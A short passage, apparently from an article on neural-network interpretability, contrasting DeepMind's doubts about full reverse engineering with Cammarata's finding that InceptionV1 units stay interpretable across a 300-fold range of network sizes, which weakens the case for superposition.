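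The technical outlook has also improved since DeepMind's announcement, in which DeepMind gave superposition as its first reason for thinking that full reverse engineering was out of reach. Cammarata, who disputes the evidence for superposition, wants AI agents to run many experiments on a network's units. Cammarata retrained the improved version of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and could interpret the units at every size. In the smallest networks, a unit might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate units for particular kinds. According to the theory of superposition, the small networks should have packed unrelated things together.

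Cammarata's results weaken one of DeepMind's reasons but not the others. Readable units don't prevent self-repair or explain what happens over hours of work with outside tools. Even if AI agents labeled and tested every unit, people would still need a short summary and a way to find out what it leaves out.
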